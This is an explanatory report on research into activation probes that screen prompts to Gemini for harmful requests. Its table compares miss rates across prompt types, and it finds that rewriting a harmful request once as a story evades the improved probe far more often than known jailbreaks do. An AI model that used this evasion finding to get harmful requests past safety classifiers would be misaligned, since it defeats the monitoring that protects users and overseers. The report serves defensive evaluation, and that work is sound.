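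The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations. They kept long prompts, known jailbreaks and story versions of harmful requests for testing. To make the stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, without feedback from the probe. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each classifier missed. The simple probe averages a score over the whole prompt, while the improved one looks for the most suspicious short passage. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, with instructions to classify the prompt:

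| Harmful prompts | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Story versions | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both probes were trained on the same kinds of data, which included no long prompts, so the improved design solved most of the problem with long prompts by itself. Another probe did slightly better after training on long prompts, missing 1.3% of the harmful ones, but that training cost 22 times as much. Changing the design can therefore sometimes replace harder or more varied training examples.

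The new design barely helped with the stories. The improved probe missed 42.5% of them but only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, so a developer who tested it only on known jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated its robustness. The known jailbreaks were even easier to catch than plain short requests, perhaps because of their unusual wording.

Kramár and colleagues call the story test "adaptive red teaming", but it is weaker than an attack designed against the finished probe. A more complicated search modelled on PAIR, which they tried first, was not significantly better than a single rewrite, so here a simple change of style was about as hard for the classifiers as a more elaborate attack. They did not test whether adding stories to the training data would fix the weakness.

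Part of the miss rate was deliberate, because the researchers set each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack. They also found that using the probe for most prompts and sending the 8% or so with the least certain results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
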